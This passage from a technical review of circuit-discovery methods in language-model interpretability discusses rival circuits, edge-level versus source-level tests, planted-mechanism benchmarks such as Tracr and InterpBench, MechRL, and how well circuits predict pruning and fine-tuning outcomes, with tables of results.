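Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rivals should be common. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, whichever other edges are present. Ten edges can form 252 circuits of five edges each. If we can distinguish only 100 outputs, at least three of these circuits must produce the same one. The number of circuits grows rapidly with the number of edges, so for a fixed set of prompts, many circuits must have nearly the same effect.

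But two circuits can match each other without matching the full model. The theorem assumes that circuits stay close to the full model's output. Its main version also assumes that a pair with low overlap and matching effects exists. Its assumption that contributions are additive fails wherever one component reacts to the loss of another, as backup heads do. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether a particular circuit has a rival.

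Trying every circuit would settle the question. Méloux and colleagues did this only for tiny networks, and in their experiments with up to five neurons per hidden layer, they had to leave out the densest circuits. These networks are far smaller than any useful language model.

### Different edges, same computation

Finding two different circuits also does not necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The study drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a fifth condition that mixed them. It used ACDC to find one circuit for each of three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

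Pythia-70m often failed at the task. These are the results for the other four models, in percent:

| | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m | Pythia-1b | Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 58.9 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 38.5 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 55.7 | 43.0 | 46.5 | 36.6 |
| Benefit that carries over to other conditions | 92.6 | 96.4 | 94.4 | 97.0 |

The first row matters most to anyone who plans to run a search only once. Two circuits in Pythia-1.4b shared well under half of their edges, even when the words came from the same band. Changing the band lowered the overlap by only about two points.

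For the last row, the study started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. These extra edges helped nearly as much in the other conditions, whereas edges that specialised in rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. The study calls this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialised but their differences have little effect on what they can do.

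The edges common to all five conditions weren't enough by themselves. In Pythia-1.4b, they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all four models. Keeping only the edges found in every condition can therefore discard most of a mechanism that a majority vote would keep.

Transfer between the bands wasn't perfect. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The study attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. This is plausible, because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on a subject-verb agreement task, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger. The edges specific to one band carried over well on that task too.

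The study also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt the activation came from at least 94% of the time. However, the swap worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, so this is weak evidence about how the model computes it.

### Would the tests notice two real mechanisms?

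Good transfer means little if the tests would show it for any pair of circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore includes a positive control in which small transformers learned two rules. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it has to give a memorised answer that depends only on the prompt's final word. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers.

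The same analysis separated the two rules. Circuits for one rule overlapped by 79% across repeated runs, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 14% for random circuits of the same sizes. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all. The analysis can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they use different kinds of components, but two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

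The study also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so two conditions could use the same edge at different positions and still seem to share a mechanism. Its main results use ACDC, and it leaves trained masks to future work.

### Testing only the edges we kept

How we run a circuit can hide differences between circuits. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. An *edge-level* test keeps only the first edge, while a *source-level* test keeps all of A's outgoing edges, including the one to C.

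For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was higher in the source-level test by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4b and 22 points in Pythia-70m. A core that lacks most of the necessary connections can therefore look almost complete. Masks over whole heads always keep every outgoing edge, so two head masks may work equally well because of connections that neither search examined separately.

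### Prompts, wording and settings

Sampling new prompts changes the result even when the task and templates stay the same. In their study of variance, Wu and colleagues trace part of this variation to the way EAP-IG multiplies the average slope over all steps by the total change in the activation. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the slope is 0, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the slope is 10. The true effect is 0 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 5 by the total change of 1 and gives 5.

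Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in that step, so it gives 1. They prove that when several branches simply add up, CEAP ranks them by their true effects, which EAP-IG doesn't always do. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. In models up to Pythia-2.8B, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The proof covers the ranking of separate branches. It doesn't show that a circuit is unique, and it doesn't extend to trained masks.

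A better scoring method won't remove differences that are really in the model, such as those that Wu and colleagues found between templates. They also tried models trained to have sparse weights, since sparsity might force a model to use one circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that this helped.

Changes that should be irrelevant can also alter the circuits a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in their names, and the resulting circuits became less similar as EAP was allowed to keep more edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving ACDC's threshold to the next value tested changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. But the benefit that carried over between conditions changed by at most 5.5 points, so the conclusion about transfer was much more stable than the list of edges.

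### A procedure for repeated searches

For a trained mask, these results suggest the following steps:

1. **Change only the seed.** Train at least three masks on the same prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. **Resample the prompts.** Keep the templates fixed at first, then repeat the search for each template separately. Otherwise we can't tell random variation from a difference between templates.
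3. **Search for a rival.** Add the overlap penalty, but keep the density, replacement values and target the same. Chen and colleagues note that Edge Pruning's way of enforcing its target sparsity prevents adding this penalty directly, so this step needs a method with an ordinary penalty on each edge.
4. **Swap the circuits.** Test every circuit on the prompts used to find the others, with only its own edges switched on.
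5. **Ablate the rivals separately and together.** If the behaviour survives each separate ablation but not the joint one, the model probably has two pathways. If each separate ablation destroys it, the circuits aren't independent alternatives.
6. **Report how often each edge appears.** Build a circuit from the edges kept in most runs and test it like any other.

The majority circuit in the last step can leave out interchangeable edges. If three edges are interchangeable and each run keeps one of them at random, each appears in about a third of the runs, so the majority circuit contains none of them. In that case, the report should list the alternatives as a group. However, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a majority vote across runs raised accuracy by about five points.

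Repeated runs are practical on GPT-2 small, but five runs of Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B would take 5,600 GPU-hours. Finding one circuit in the full model and repeating the search only among that circuit's components would take less compute. This would show whether the choice of edges is stable, but it would miss any rival circuit that uses other components.

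## Testing on planted mechanisms and on practical predictions

Five searches that agree on a circuit may all have made the same mistake, so we need evidence from outside the search to check it. We can compare the circuit with a mechanism that someone built into the network or with a circuit that people worked out by hand. We can also use it to make a prediction about the full model, then test that prediction.

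### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training, so we know what every head and MLP layer does. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, with zeros as replacement values, on a two-layer Tracr network that outputs the share of x's in the text so far and a three-layer one that reverses a list. The masks recovered both circuits perfectly.

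These are easy cases because most weights and activations in a Tracr network are exactly zero, and no two quantities share the same neurons. The list-reversing network was also the one where Bhaskar and colleagues struggled to set the penalty. A bad setting is obvious when the right circuit is known, but on a language model it produces a different circuit with no known answer to check it against.

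### Training a network to follow a circuit

To get known circuits in networks with more ordinary weights, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench*, 85 to follow circuits from Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified IOI circuit. They swapped activations between prompts, as in DAS, but changed the network's weights until each swap had the effect expected from the circuit.

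Swapping only the components in the circuit isn't enough. Suppose the network should compute $3x+2$ in component A, and its output is the sum of three components:

$$A=3x+2,\qquad B=x,\qquad C=-x$$

For $x=1$ the output is 5, which is correct. If we give A its value from $x=4$, the output becomes 14, as predicted. But if we give B its value from $x=4$, the output becomes 8, so B affects the answer even though it isn't in the circuit.

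Gupta and colleagues therefore add a loss for every component $V$ outside the circuit:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\;M_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the right answer to prompt $b$, and $M_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $V$ takes its value from prompt $s$. In the example, this penalises the change from 5 to 8. In the 16 main models, swapping a component outside the circuit then changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and in most cases never.

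Even so, these circuits depend on the replacement value. In one model, half of the components outside the circuit changed at least 75% of answers when set to zero. They changed none when replaced with mean activations or activations from other prompts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though they also consider setting components to zero unreliable.

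Training also swaps only one component outside the planted circuit at a time, whereas a mask ablates them all together. In some models, especially those that output a number, ablating them all greatly reduced accuracy, so it may be correct for a mask to keep extra components in such a model. The problem is smaller when the ablated components are given activations from other prompts. Under that kind of ablation, the ten planted circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* nearly always gave the model's answer.

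### How masks score, and what carries over

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by how well they ranked the planted edges above all others. ACDC did better than the component masks of Cao and colleagues, with a randomly chosen ACDC score being higher than a randomly chosen component-mask score about 74% of the time. Edge masks came a close third, behind ACDC and EAP-IG, though their difference from EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Part of the component masks' disadvantage comes from the scoring, because a component mask can't drop a single edge between two components that it keeps.

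The way the networks were trained may also matter. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because they had trained every model until it passed all the swap tests. Learning a mask requires gradients, while ACDC doesn't use them. The researchers call their benchmark a worst-case test and argue that a method that fails on it won't work on a large language model, but a method that failed because of the small gradients might do better on a model with ordinary training.

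It is also hard to generalize from a good score on these test models to ordinary language models. The IOI model has six layers with four heads each, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Each test model does only one task, so no component has to be shared between tasks.

The training also discourages backup heads. If a head outside the circuit could supply the right name whenever the name mover fails, it would still push the output towards the original name after a swap. The output would then not change as the circuit predicts, and training would penalise the head. InterpBench is therefore a weak test of whether masks can handle backup name movers, which GPT-2 small is known to have.

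### Planting a behaviour by fine-tuning

A more realistic test is to plant something in a real language model. Chang and colleagues (2024) built two benchmarks for finding the neurons where a model stores memorised text, one with a known answer and one that tests practical use. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), hard concrete masks showed promise at finding the right neurons. But removing the neurons that such methods found often damaged the model's memory of other texts too, so neurons that store one text may also store others.

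It is hard to plant a behaviour in a known location by fine-tuning. If researchers let training change only a few chosen neurons, they know where the behaviour is, but it is probably more concentrated than a natural behaviour and easier to find. If they let training change every weight, they know which behaviour they added but not where it is in the model.

The weights that changed most during fine-tuning are also an unreliable reference for checking a circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues mention that Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning enhanced mechanisms the model already had. In that case, a correct circuit would include many components that fine-tuning barely changed.

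A clear advantage of planted behaviours is that the model before fine-tuning is an excellent null model. It has nearly all the same knowledge as the fine-tuned model and lacks only the planted behaviour, so it is a closer comparison than an early checkpoint. A recovery rate on planted behaviours should be more informative if the study also trains a mask on the model before fine-tuning.

### What agreement with a human-found circuit shows

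The hand-made IOI circuit is still the most common reference, but it has gaps. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of single components in GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts and found that some heads outside the circuit had larger effects than some heads inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the version of the circuit used to score ACDC omits that layer because Wang and colleagues studied only heads. A method that keeps the layer could therefore be marked wrong.

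The comparison between heads is weaker evidence against the circuit, because a head can belong to the circuit and still have a small effect on its own. For example, a backup name mover does little while the main name movers are working.

Seth and colleagues compared six methods on IOI. The two middle columns give the recovered share for circuits that keep 70% of the components. The last column counts how many of 15 reference heads were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components:

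| Method | Contrast activations | Zeros | Reference heads in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

A random choice of 15 components would include 1.4 of the reference heads on average. Finding nine or ten is far above that, so these methods and the people who found the circuit are probably detecting something real. But they used similar prompts and interventions, so they may share some mistakes. IBCircuit, the only trained mask here, found five. ACDC did about as well as chance, which Seth and colleagues attribute to forcing its circuits to a fixed size.

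CD-T tracks how much of each activation comes from a chosen source. Seth and colleagues point out that its circuit is faithful yet shares no heads with the reference. These two results describe different sets of components, which makes the contrast less striking. The faithful circuit contains about 109 components, while the overlap covers only the top 15. Twelve of those 15 are MLP layers, which the reference leaves out. The other three are heads, and three heads chosen at random would usually include none from the reference either.

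When a learned mask disagrees with a human-found circuit, people may have missed a component, the search may have kept one only because of the replacement values, or the model may have two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work which found that moderate overlap between circuits doesn't predict faithfulness, so overlap can't replace the other tests.

### MechRL's three checks

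*MechRL* argues that its circuits are real by using components that people had already identified. It trains one policy on twelve behaviours, then uses that policy to remove edges for seven new ones. Each circuit has to pass three checks: it should contain the known components, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail.

Six of the new behaviours have published components:

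| Behaviour | Edges kept | Known components found |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 628 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogisms | 1,175 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogisms | 779 | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 3 of 3 |

*MechRL* concludes that the circuits capture the actual mechanisms, since people found these components without using the policy's reward. Finding 42 of 44 looks impressive, but it depends on what counts as finding a component. Bhaskar and colleagues, in their own comparison, count a component if the circuit keeps at least one of its edges. Each head in GPT-2 small has over 400 edges. If we keep 480 of the model's edges at random, the chance that a given head keeps at least one is

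$$1-\Big(1-\frac{480}{32{,}491}\Big)^{412}\approx 0.998$$

By that rule, random circuits would also include nearly all the known components. It is therefore more useful to compare the share of known components in the circuit with the share of *all* components in it. Including 11 of 12 known components is good evidence if the circuit touches 40 of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers, but almost no evidence if it touches 150.

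The policy also chooses from 3,000 edges that EAP-IG has already selected, so EAP-IG may account for some of its success in finding the known components. At equal size, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP-IG's top-ranked edges on nine of the ten behaviours compared. This is evidence that the policy chooses edges well, but it doesn't show how much each method contributed to finding the known components.

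Ablating the circuits lowered the faithfulness score to between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no better than having no circuit. Interpreting this result also requires the score after ablating a random circuit of equal size. The seventh behaviour, naming capital cities, couldn't be compared with known components because it has no published circuit, which is usually also true of behaviours in large models.

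### Predicting what the full model will do

A prediction about the full model can be tested without any reference circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a simple one, that an edge that matters in the circuit also matters in the model. For each edge $e$ in the circuit, they measured

$$m_e=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M\setminus e),\qquad c_e=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C\setminus e)$$

where $M\setminus e$ is the model without the edge and $C\setminus e$ is the circuit without it. On four tasks in GPT-2 small, every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Removing some other edges slightly changed the circuit's predictions but not the model's, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any insight from a circuit on the full model. This test covers only the edges the mask kept,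 so it can't reveal an important edge that the mask left out.

We can also use a circuit to predict which prompts the model will get wrong, as Gao and colleagues did with very long lists. We should write down the prediction before looking at the model's answers, and compare it with a simple baseline. Suppose the model fails on 20% of prompts. A rule based on the circuit picks out 100 prompts, and the model fails on 60 of them, three times the normal rate. But if the model also fails on 58 of the 100 longest prompts, the circuit adds little to what we could predict from prompt length alone.

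A prediction about an edit should cover both what will change and what will stay the same. For example, the hand edit to emoticons by Bushnaq and colleagues worked but had side effects on other text. A successful edit, like a successful DAS swap, shows only that the edited part can control the behaviour.

### When localisation is a poor guide to changing a model

Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating where a model stores a fact did not predict whether editing there would succeed. One reason is that an edit can overwrite an answer at a later layer without changing the place it came from.

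Seth and colleagues tested a different use, which was to remove 30% of the heads and MLP blocks from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and keep those that a method ranked highest. They measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the full model scores 75.5%. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The full model's is 11:

| How they ranked the parts | Accuracy retained | Perplexity |
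|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the loss) | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Size of weights | 50.1% | 3,335 |

IBCircuit's trained mask did well, but Taylor, a standard pruning method not designed to find circuits, did slightly better. EAP-IG best preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but the model then answered 43% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

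Across ten ranking methods, those with higher faithfulness under contrast activations tended to retain less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). One likely reason is that contrast activations preserve whatever the two prompts share, while pruning removes it. However, this was the most extreme case in a wider set of tests, and the correlation changed sign between tasks. The results are good evidence against relying on faithfulness to choose what to prune, but only weak evidence that faithful circuits are generally worse for pruning.

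The results were different when Seth and colleagues stored most of the model's weights with fewer bits and protected the highest-ranked parts. Faithfulness under ablation predicted how much accuracy survived (correlation 0.73), but faithfulness with contrast activations didn't (0.23, not significant). They suggest that rounding errors are more like zeroing than like a swap. The 0.73 correlation is based on nine methods and has a p-value of 0.031, so it needs repeating.

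They also fine-tuned only the 30% of parts that each method ranked highest, using 500 BoolQ examples:

| What they trained | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit's top 30% | 69.7% | 12.1 |
| A random 30% | 66.7% | 11.7 |
| Everything | 67.7% | 14.2 |

The three-point lead over the random mask is about one standard error, because the test had only 300 questions. Over 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference between chosen and random parts was −0.1 points. Both the chosen and the random parts protected the model's general ability, because freezing 70% of the model was enough. Without the random mask for comparison, this protection would have looked like a successful prediction from the circuit.
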